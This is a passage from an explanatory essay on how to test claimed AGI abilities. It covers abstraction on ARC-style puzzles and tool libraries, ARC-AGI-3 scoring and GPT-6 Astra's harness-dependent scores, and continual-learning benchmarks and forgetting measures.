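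Part of the drop is expected, because a system with a 90 percent chance of passing each exercise, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. The more interesting cases are those in which a model wrote a correct program for a rule and then broke that rule in another exercise. But people also make mistakes with rules they know, and we can't tell how unusual this is without a human baseline for the five exercises. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort.

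Several rules can fit the same examples, so someone has to decide which one counts as correct. In one puzzle, every row of a three-by-three grid contains one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row. One program for generating further examples keeps the grids three cells wide, while another allows wider grids and divides each row into thirds. Both fit the examples, but a solver could hardly guess the second from them. When Beger and colleagues checked the models' programs against the broader versions of the puzzles, accuracy fell to about 3 percent. They therefore used the narrower versions, and acknowledge that their classification exercise tests whether a model follows the intended rule, not whether its own rule is unreasonable.

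Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, for the 16 concepts. The best of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 percent. The model's apparent ability therefore depends heavily on how many correct grids the tester requires as evidence that it has found a puzzle's rule.

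They also looked for abstractions inside the model. They recorded its internal activity after it had read a puzzle's examples, then measured how often puzzles of the same kind produced more similar activity than puzzles of different kinds. Chance would give 50 percent. At one later layer, the rate was 73 percent for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64.5 percent for puzzles with the same ConceptARC concept. So the model's internal states reflect some abstractions, though not mainly the ones the benchmark's designers had in mind. Mondorf and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. Testing whether the model relies on these states would require altering them and checking whether its answers change accordingly.

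### Libraries and home-made tools

Tools are easier to examine than abstractions because anyone can open a program that an agent has written and check a log to see when the agent runs it. In library learning, a system solves problems by writing programs and saves useful parts for later.

A well-known early example is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021. It alternated between solving problems and searching its solutions for shared parts, and it favoured new functions that reduced the combined length of the library and the solutions. For example, a ten-line routine that appears in six programs takes up 60 lines, but storing it once and calling it with one line in each program takes only 16. Abstraction can then be measured by how much it shortens the code. DreamCoder could also build on its own functions, for example by using one that finds the largest number in a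 list to write a program that sorts the list.

Later systems used language models to write the library, and their developers reported higher scores. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two of these systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, on mathematics problems and found that they hardly ever reused a function. The gains seemed to come mainly from correcting mistakes and comparing several attempts at the same problem. Their follow-up on LEGO-Prover, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), found no evidence that the system directly reused the lemmas it had learned. They want testers to track how a system uses its library and to give the version without a library the same computing budget, because otherwise a system can pass a test of tool making by using more computation.

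Newer benchmarks record reuse directly. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 126 repetitive tasks, such as analysing the history of five software projects instead of one. The agents could save a successful sequence of tool calls as a program and run it again. With this option, GPT-5.2's successes rose from 109 to 114, and its average token use fell by 79 percent. Current agents can clearly make tools and benefit from them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) describes a model that invented its own shorthand and wrote software for each unfamiliar game. But SkillCraft's tasks are repetitive by design, and its instructions tell agents that they can save skills, so the benchmark gives little indication of whether an agent would notice a less obvious pattern.

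*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) makes the pattern harder to exploit. Its 180 tasks are divided into 30 families, and the tasks in each family share a hidden procedure. An agent practises on three tasks from a family, and a separate call to a language model turns the record of its attempts into written skills. The testers then freeze the skills and give the agent three harder tasks, which change the context, offer tempting shortcuts or require several skills at once.

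The skills often helped with the practice tasks but not with new ones. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with skills written by people and revised them after practice. It then solved 51 percent of the practice tasks when it repeated them, compared with 38 percent without skills, but 39 percent of the new tasks with or without skills. Agents also often did better with the raw record of their earlier attempts than with the skills distilled from it. An agent can therefore benefit from experience without abstracting anything, and one can detect this only by comparing its performance using the skills with its performance using the raw record.

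### Sutton's five steps

In all these tests, somebody else sets the problems from which the system abstracts. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), wants agents to set such problems for themselves. His proposed architecture, OaK, creates abstractions continually in five steps, which MIT CSAIL lists in its announcement of a talk on the subject. A delivery robot could go through them as follows:

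1. It creates a new feature, something it can detect, such as being at a lift.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns to solve the subproblem, so that it can reach a lift from anywhere in the building.
4. It learns a model of what the solution does, including where the robot ends up.
5. It plans with this model and treats "go to the lift" as a single move.

A tester could look for these steps inside an agent, for example by checking whether the robot has a feature for lifts and whether removing its model of reaching them makes its plans worse. However, the steps are a design for one kind of agent. A language model may form abstractions differently, so requiring all five steps of every system would be unfair.

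### A worked specification

To test whether an agent learns a procedure from its work and can use it again, a tester could invent one that exists nowhere else, such as a fictional shipping company's method for calculating the last two characters of a parcel code from the parcel's weight and destination. She could then write 40 office tasks that all depend on this procedure, such as correcting an invoice or tracing a lost parcel, without mentioning that they are related. Each task would include enough valid codes for an agent to work out the procedure from scratch.

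The agent does 20 of the tasks, and the tester tells it after each one whether its result was right. It can take notes and write programs. The tester then freezes the notes and programs and gives the other 20 tasks to four copies of the agent, with the same token budget and no feedback.

| Copy | What it keeps | What it means if the full copy does better |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent's notes and programs | |
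| Record | Only a raw record of the first 20 tasks | The notes and programs are more useful than the record |
| Unrelated | Notes and programs from 20 office tasks without the procedure | General practice does not explain the gain |
| Wiped | Nothing | Experience helped |

Suppose the full copy solves 16 tasks and the wiped copy solves 9. Both copies solve eight of the tasks, only the full copy solves another eight, and only the wiped copy solves one. If the copies were equally good, the nine tasks that just one copy solved would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, only about 4 percent of the time.

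This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 20 tasks depend on the same procedure and one lucky note could account for the whole lead. The tester should therefore repeat the experiment with ten different procedures and pass the agent only if the full copy beats each of the others on at least nine. If the full copy were no better than another copy, it would beat that copy on nine or more procedures by chance about 1% of the time. The tester should also delete the program that contains the procedure and check that the lead shrinks.

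The test measures whether the agent turns experience into notes and tools that improve its later work on related tasks. It compares the agent with itself, so it needs no human reference class. An outsider writes the tasks and a program scores them, so two testers should reach the same verdict.

A critic could accept the result and still deny that the agent learned an abstraction. She could say that it only combined arithmetic it already knew, though the same is true of most people who learn a new procedure at work. If she thinks of an abstraction as something inside the model, she could point out that the model's weights haven't changed and that all the learning is in the files. She could also object that a formula in a file is not understanding. The tester could add exercises like those in PotARCin, such as spotting an invalid code or working out a destination from a code, but the critic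 might not accept those either. Because the tester planted the procedure in all 40 tasks, a pass is also only weak evidence that the agent would find useful patterns in ordinary work, where they are rarer and not planted.

A failed test can be just as hard to interpret. A very capable agent might work out the procedure afresh every time, so the wiped copy would solve all 20 tasks and the full copy could not beat it. The tester would then have to set harder tasks or compare how many tokens the copies use, as Chen and colleagues did.

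## How could one test whether a system works across environments without retraining?

An agent that learns a shipping company's procedures from its own work could still be useless in that company's warehouse. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) want a system that can handle this kind of change. It would operate in environments that nobody has artificially constrained and adapt to novel scenarios without the "manual labor/downtime of comprehensive re-training". In their example, someone tells a factory system to stop assembling one product immediately, gives it the specification of another and a few new tools, and expects it to start on the new product.

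This wording leaves open which environments the system has to cope with and what counts as retraining.

### What counts as retraining

Retraining could mean any change to a system's weights. A system could then pass even if an engineer wrote a new manual for every environment. But Steunebrink and colleagues object to the work and the lost time, which suggests that retraining means human labour or downtime. Under that definition, the manual would count against the system, but adjusting its own weights as it works would not.

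| What happens in a new environment | Retraining, if that means changed weights? | Retraining, if that means labour or downtime? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer trains the model on it | Yes | Yes |
| The system adjusts its own weights as it works | Yes | No |
| An engineer writes a prompt that explains it | No | Yes |
| An engineer builds a harness for it | No | Yes |
| The system writes its own notes or programs | No | No |
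| The system uses the same general harness as before | No | No |

The labour reading fits better with why people want such a system. If a factory owner has to hire engineers for every new product, it matters little to the owner whether they change the weights. The word "comprehensive" is still vague, since an hour spent on a prompt is labour but hardly comprehensive retraining. The simplest limit is zero labour for any particular environment.

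Steunebrink and colleagues argued that a deployed neural network could not meet their criterion because its weights never change after training. That doesn't follow if a network can learn in context, and the results below are good evidence that some can, at least in games.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, in March 2026. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. Nobody tells it what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. The picture changes only when the player acts, so speed doesn't matter.

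One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player has to work this out from how coloured shapes behave. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that an agent sometimes passes it by luck, and later ones combine the rules the player has met so far.

The designers wanted to test learning rather than general knowledge, so the games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects, and no conventions such as green for "go". *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a practical test of novelty, under which two games are too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as their separate solutions combined. If each game has a 100-line solution, for example, the pair fails when a single program of 100 lines or fewer solves both.

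Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

### From moves to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that an agent completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)²

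If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, its score is (10 ÷ 20)² = 0.25. It would score 1 with 10 actions and 0.01 with 100. The designers squared the ratio because they thought a score of 0.5 was too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions. Unfinished levels score zero. Reasoning and tool use don't count as actions, so an agent can reason for as long as its budget allows without a penalty.

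Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. Suppose a game has five levels, and the agent matches the baseline on all of them except the third, where it takes 20 actions instead of 10. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 1) ÷ 15 = 85%

A system that never finishes the fifth level of a game can't score more than 10 ÷ 15, or 67 percent, on that game, however efficiently it plays the other levels. The final score is the average over all games.

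An agent that beats the baseline can earn up to 1.15 on a level, which helps make up for a weaker level elsewhere. However, the paper's equation caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of 1.32, while the accompanying text gives the maximum score as 115 percent. Two programmers working from the paper could therefore calculate different scores for the same moves.

The baseline comes from members of the public who played each game once, without instructions, at a testing centre in San Francisco. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among only the people who completed it.

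When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished the public game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on these games. An agent that scores 100 percent therefore performs well above the average participant.

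The scoring rules have also changed. Originally, the baseline was the second-best player on each level, which made scores depend too much on luck, and the score for each level was capped at 1. ARC Prize found that the new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point. According to its list of updates, it has also issued new versions of more than a dozen public games. A score is therefore meaningful only alongside the versions of the games and rules that produced it.

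### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and OpenAI's president suggested that it might mark the arrival of AGI, as Axios reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026).

ARC Prize tested Astra on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize published the results for six levels of reasoning effort.

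| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Most people quoted the best figure in each column, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences within the adapter column may be chance. The difference between the columns is too large to be chance, at least 35 points at every level of effort. Astra scored higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

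With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines learned to finish the games. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human participants received about $13 per game they attempted. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000-per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

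News reports soon compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that The Next Web had made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

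OpenAI also revised some of the figures in its launch announcement after publishing it. Forlini (2026) reported the changes the next day in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. According to The Next Web, OpenAI changed Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back, and also changed scores for a rival's model in mathematics, for Sol in hacking and for Anthropic's models in health. None of the changed figures was an ARC-AGI-3 score.

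The ARC-AGI-3 figure changed from 98.6 percent in the draft that journalists received in advance to 99.99 percent in the published announcement. OpenAI probably replaced the result at maximum effort with the one at high effort, since ARC Prize's table contains both, although the table gives the high-effort result as 99.9 percent. OpenAI made all of these edits to its own announcement, so they give no reason to doubt ARC Prize's measurements.

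### Is the harness part of the system?

ARC Prize originally tested models with little more than a five-sentence prompt and a record of the game. It had asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried these harnesses on the other games. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent with a harness from Duke University and zero without it. On the game bp35, it scored zero with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that scores with custom harnesses partly measure the human intelligence that went into designing the harnesses.

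In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. Its researchers had reviewed Sol's games and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had a record of its moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

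OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, as it does in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

Chollet responded by distinguishing two kinds of harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that using different settings for different companies makes models harder to compare. By September, ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result.

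The comparison with people is a good reason to count such settings as part of the system. The human participants could remember their plans from one move to the next, so if a model normally keeps its reasoning, a test that removes it impairs the model in a way that no participant was impaired. The settings also stayed the same for all 55 games, so Astra moved from one game to the next without human intervention.

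However, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. Outsiders can also read these notes, but not the reasoning that the adapter preserves. A model whose score falls by more than a third when it has to decide what to write down has a weakness that would matter in any job where a colleague takes over its work.

However, that weakness is in keeping notes and doesn't show that Astra needs retraining. On either reading of retraining, the adapter's score is more relevant. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies and finding out how much a model depends on its maker's software.

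A result from August 2026 is harder to classify. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 100 percent, completing all 183 levels of the 25 public games. AVO gives the model tools and a lasting memory, and a supervisor program intervenes when progress stalls. The 30 percent matches ARC Prize's official score for Opus 5, which normally comes from the semi-private games, so the two scores may be for different games.

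The public games are also a poor test of a harness, because its designers can study them in advance. ARC Prize showed this by publishing a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human solutions. There is no indication that NVIDIA did anything similar. Its engineers had already used AVO to speed up code for graphics chips, and they describe it as the same agent with different tools and a different evaluation. But under the labour reading, tools that someone makes for a new environment count against a system. A test on the semi-private games would show whether AVO can work without further adjustments, at least within this format.

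Many choices in a harness fall between a general setting and a solution to a particular game. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the benchmark doesn't specify how a harness should manage the model's memory, tools and planning, or whether it should request one action at a time or a whole sequence from the model. A rule about who makes these choices is easier to apply than a list of permitted features. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, for example, Astra wrote its own program to find a way through the maze in tu93, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. A human engineer who supplied the same programs would have been helping the system.

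Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses shows what a model was trained on before the test. A developer could generate thousands of games in the same style and train a model on them, and the model would then need no retraining for the real ones. *ARC-AGI-3* counts this as a form of overfitting. ARC Prize made the format public in a July 2025 preview, more than a year before Astra came out. ARC Prize has published no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on such games, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

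### Other pools of games

Researchers used existing video games for this purpose long before ARC-AGI-3. In 2015 DeepMind reported a program that learned to play 49 Atari games using the same algorithm and settings. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the results are evidence that the learning method is general, not that a system can move between games without retraining.

Language models don't need separate training for each game. OpenAI says that Sol completed Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and also beat the card game Slay the Spire. Both games are long and varied, and their makers designed them to entertain people rather than to expose machines' weaknesses. But Pokémon FireRed dates from 2004, and the internet is full of advice on how to win it, so a model trained on that advice may hardly need to explore.

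New games reduce this problem. Sol has also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended, though advice about the first game would still have helped. These are also individual demonstrations with no stated number of attempts or human baseline, so they show that the model can win, but not how reliably it wins or how quickly it learns compared with people.

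A program could generate an unlimited number of games that nobody has written about. However, a developer who has the program, or a good imitation of it, can train a model on its output, and a thousand generated games may differ only in their maps and colours. Many of these would fail the novelty test for ARC-AGI-3, and somebody would then have to invent games that pass.

A tester can also use several unrelated benchmarks. *Schema* (2026) evaluates an agent on ARC-AGI-3 and two other benchmarks, whereas *VISTA* (2026), which also builds a harness for Claude Opus 5, reports results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. If the same harness works on benchmarks with different formats, its designers are less likely to have tailored it to one of them.

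ARC Prize plans to release a new benchmark roughly once a year. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), which would be a different criterion from working across environments without retraining.

### Can a finite pool support the word "any"?

When people say that a general system should work in any environment, "any" has to refer to some population narrower than all possible environments, because no method does better than another on average over all possible problems. If "any" meant "every", one failure would disprove the claim that a system meets this requirement, but no number of successes could prove it.

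A sample can support a claim about the population it comes from. If a system solved all 55 games in a random sample, one could be 95 percent confident that it would solve at least 94 percent of the population. If it solved all 500 games in a larger sample, one could be equally confident that it would solve over 99 percent. But a larger sample of grid games gives no statistical information about how the system would perform in warehouses, because the sample contains no warehouses.

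The games in ARC-AGI-3 are not a random sample of what people usually mean by "environments". One small studio made them under shared rules, and ARC Prize acknowledges that their fixed rules and definite goals don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Results may not even carry over from one set of its games to another. The paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's scores with the official harness, 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the leaderboard, fit the paper's description better.

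"Any" can also mean "whichever one you choose". A tester could let a sceptic choose the environments after the developer has finished the system, as long as ordinary people can cope with them. The sceptic would look for weak points that a random sample might miss. Passing many such challenges would be stronger evidence that the system works in any environment, although a single failure would show little about how often it fails in ordinary use.

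### A specification

The following test uses the labour reading of retraining and a population of environments broader than grid games but still cheap enough to build.

| Parameter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Pool | An independent studio creates 300 environments: 100 games, 100 unfamiliar office programs and 100 simulated machines. An auditor draws 60 at random. |
| Human standard | At least 10 of 20 adults complete each environment on their first attempt. |
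| Freeze date | The developer gives the auditor the weights, harness, prompts and settings before the studio starts work. No person changes them afterwards. |
| Permitted adapters | One adapter for all 60 environments, available to every customer and without information about the test. It may preserve reasoning, summarise long records and run code that the system writes. |
| Changes by the system | It may write notes and programs or adjust its own weights, without help. It starts each environment from the frozen version. |
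| Success in one environment | It reaches the goal with no more than twice the actions of the median person who did so. |
| Passing the test | It succeeds in at least 54 of the 60. |

A system that can handle 80 percent of the studio's environments would pass about 3 percent of the time, while one that can handle 95 percent would pass about 97 percent of the time. The auditor should also repeat the test with a minimal harness like ARC Prize's and publish that score separately to show how much of the result depends on the adapter. The second score would not affect the verdict.

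Astra's score of 99.9 percent would not pass. The adapter seems to meet the conditions, but the games were older than the model and all had the same format. The freeze date is the most expensive rule to follow. Developers can prepare for the pool once they have seen its format, so each new generation of models needs new environments. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on people to get 135.

A critic who counts any change to the weights as retraining could forbid the system to change them and leave the rest of the test as it is. Steunebrink and colleagues might have a more serious objection, because a simulated machine is still an artificially constrained environment. To satisfy them, the studio would have to include some real factories, where every failed attempt uses up materials and time.

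## How could one test whether a system learns in real time?

People who require a general intelligence to learn in real time usually want it to keep learning after release, learn quickly enough, make few mistakes while learning, and retain what it already knows. A system can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a factory system may take on a new product without retraining, but it may spoil ten thousand parts while learning, and it may have forgotten the old product by the time a customer orders it again.

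| Example | Learns during use | Learns within a minute | Needs few examples | Remembers a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot without a memory gets a new rule for writing dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A photo app gets three pictures of a new colleague and processes them overnight | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A spam filter updates itself each night from thousands of reported messages | Yes | No | No | Yes |
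| A program plays a million simulated games in a minute, then deletes what it learned | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A company trains a model for months, then releases it | No | No | No | Yes |

A time limit could also apply to a single correction or to learning the whole skill. A robot that adjusts its weights a thousand times a second responds quickly to each fall, but it will take weeks to learn to walk if it needs a million falls.

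Continual learning, which means acquiring new knowledge or skill during use and keeping it without losing the old, combines the first and last properties. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* notes that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" interchangeably with "continual learning." Sample efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill, is separate. The spam filter learns continually but inefficiently, while the chatbot learns efficiently but not continually.

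*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) reports an experiment in which the system that forgot less also learned more slowly. Neural networks learned to recognise handwritten digits in 20 stages, each with 1,000 images rotated by a different angle. When each angle had its own small network, later stages never changed the earlier networks, so they forgot nothing. But their average accuracy was only 56 percent after one pass through the images and 67 percent after five. A single network that made five passes at each stage reached about 81 percent on each angle right after learning it, but its average had fallen to 43 percent by the end. The separate networks were also much smaller, which partly explains their low scores, but their perfect retention still gave no indication of how quickly they learned.

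### What counts as learning

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of professional tasks, describes learning with the equation

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them, and e for its latest experience. U is the procedure that turns the old weights and storage into new ones. On this definition, a system can learn by changing its weights, its storage or both. A language model might do this in four main ways.

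| Mechanism | What changes | Does the change outlast the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | The model's weights | Yes |
| In-context learning | Only the text in the model's input | No, unless the software carries the text forward |
| External notes | Files or programs that the system writes | Yes, if the system finds and uses them later |
| Test-time training | Weights or a special memory, adjusted using the input at hand | Only if the system keeps the adjustment |

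Some researchers don't think the first three columns of a notes file, so to speak, add up to learning.

A file can list the date, the mistake and the correction without improving the model's work. Google Research's *The sleep framework* (2026) argues that deployed models stay largely static despite in-context learning and cannot acquire long-term capabilities. It proposes a "sleep" phase in which a model integrates new facts while limiting damage to old knowledge.

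Richard Sutton also wants agents that never stop learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills, "totally curable". The world's complexity is a good reason for a system to keep updating, but the system could do this by changing its notes instead of its weights.

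A better reason to require that learning change a system's weights is that some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to learn from written notes. But a test can include such skills without specifying how the system must learn them. A system can also combine weight updates with external storage. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method, GEM, updates a network's weights but stores examples from earlier tasks outside the network, and alters any update that would increase the error on those examples. In the digit experiment, it reached 86 percent after one pass.

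### The matrix of scores

To measure forgetting, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test a learner on every task after it finishes each one. The results form a matrix in which R(i, j) is the score on task j after learning task i. Suppose an office assistant learns to process invoices, then refunds, then travel claims, with these scores in percent:

| Tested after learning | Invoices | Refunds | Travel claims |
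|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Invoices | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Refunds | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| Travel claims | 50 | 85 | 70 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

(50 + 85 + 70) ÷ 3 = 68.3

Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with the score right after the assistant learned it:

((50 − 70) + (85 − 90)) ÷ 2 = −12.5

A negative result means that the assistant has, on balance, forgotten. Forward transfer measures how much earlier tasks help with a task the assistant has yet to learn, relative to its score at the start:

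((20 − 10) + (30 − 10)) ÷ 2 = 15

*Beyond Static Models* is a recent survey that still lists these among the standard measures for language models.

 

*Beyond Static Models* (2026) also gives a forgetting rate, which is the average drop from each earlier task's highest score to its final score. Learning the refund task had raised the invoice score to 80, so the forgetting rate is ((80 − 50) + (90 − 85)) ÷ 2 = 17.5. Backward transfer shows a smaller loss because it leaves out that temporary improvement.

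Neither figure means much without the average accuracy. An assistant that never learned anything would have a backward transfer of zero, because it would have nothing to forget. The measures also leave out time and experience, so the matrix would look the same whether each task took a minute or a year. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often, even after every example. Each column then becomes a learning curve, which shows how much experience the learner needed.

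### A memory test on which GPT-5 scored zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes long-term memory storage as one of ten equally weighted components of its AGI score. To test it, the tester presents information, gives the system 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then questions it. The tester must ask the questions in a new session, so that the system can't reread the conversation, and must switch off external tools.

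| Type of memory | Share of the AGI score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | 4% | Apply a user's preference for the Oxford comma a week later, without a reminder |
| Meaningful | 3% | Answer questions about the plot of a 3,000-word story after 48 hours |
| Verbatim | 3% | Repeat a phone number after 48 hours |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three. Neither model's weights change after release, the new session doesn't include the earlier conversation, and the ban on tools prevents the model from searching for it. Under a strict reading of these rules, nothing could carry the information from one session to the next, so the scores were predictable without testing the models.

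The rules leave room for other readings, however, so two competent judges could disagree about the same product. The only example of an external tool is internet search, and the rules don't specify whether a memory feature built into a chat product is a tool or part of the system. It is also unclear what 48 hours' worth of experiences means for a model that thousands of people use at once. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their tests vary in precision and expect different graders to give different scores.

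Most of the items also test recall. The blog post *Continual Learning* argues that continual learning requires a system to generalise from its experiences and adapt, so storing and retrieving facts is not enough. A database can store and repeat a phone number without getting better at anything. Some items come closer to testing skill, such as using a cipher that the system learned two days earlier.

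Hendrycks and colleagues test learning within a session separately, as part of reasoning. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, then notice when the rule changes. It passes if it makes fewer than 15 errors. GPT-5 scored zero here too, but the rules of this test did not guarantee that result. Speed is also a separate component, so their framework already distinguishes abilities that "learns in real time" combines.

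### Workaround or ability?

Hendrycks and colleagues call long context and retrieval "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. A model with a long context can keep an entire codebase in its input instead of remembering it, but they object that this is inefficient and expensive, and that it breaks down when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. Retrieval software finds relevant documents and adds them to the input, but they think this conceals the lack of a memory that grows with experience. They suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, such as a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra weights.

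Critics reply that there is no principled way to distinguish a workaround from an ability. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step uses its strength in language to compensate for weak logic, yet Hendrycks and colleagues let GPT-5 do this. Expense doesn't distinguish the two either, since training a model is also very expensive. And switching off parts of a system is a fair test only if a mind has to be a single unit, but a general intelligence could consist of several parts that are not general on their own.

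The reply works against any criterion based only on mechanism. Whether to switch off the notes depends on what the tester wants to know. A psychologist who studies memory takes away a patient's notebook, but an employer has no reason to take away a worker's. The reply does not address the claim that long context and retrieval break down over weeks, which an experiment could test. If a system with notes did as well after a month as one that updated its weights, using the same resources, calling the notes a contortion would only express a preference about mechanisms.

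### Agents on a stream of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures learning by running each system twice, once keeping its experience from earlier problems and once starting fresh on every problem. The benchmark covers six domains, and the problems in each share a hidden structure. In one domain, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It can make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables change and some of what it remembers becomes false.

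The main result is the normalised gain:

(score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has achieved 0.15 of a possible 0.60 improvement, a gain of 25 percent. A model that learns nothing has a gain of zero, even if its score is high.

| Model | Keeps the full record | Keeps its own notes | Other memory software |
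|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | Claude Code: 23.9% ± 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | Mem0: 20.2% ± 5.9; ACE: 8.6% ± 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 9.4% ± 3.0 | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for several of these comparisons, but Mem0 matched the full record with GPT-5.4, and Gemini did slightly better with notes, so it is safer to conclude that memory software often adds nothing. Systems also persisted in early mistakes despite feedback. GPT-5.4 with the full record gained almost nothing on the first problem after each change in conditions, so it was adapting to current conditions but carrying little over to new ones. The study did not test systems that update their weights, and its sequences contain only tens of problems.

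A benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University has nearly the same name but tests learning from context. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, the benchmark's 1,899 tasks supply new knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country, and require the model to reason with it. A model could do well on them without remembering anything afterwards.

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures retention by repeatedly testing an agent on the same probe task. The agent works through 100 other tasks and attempts the probe after every 6 to 12 of them. Only the other tasks update its memory. In some sequences most of them help with the probe, and in others most of them interfere.

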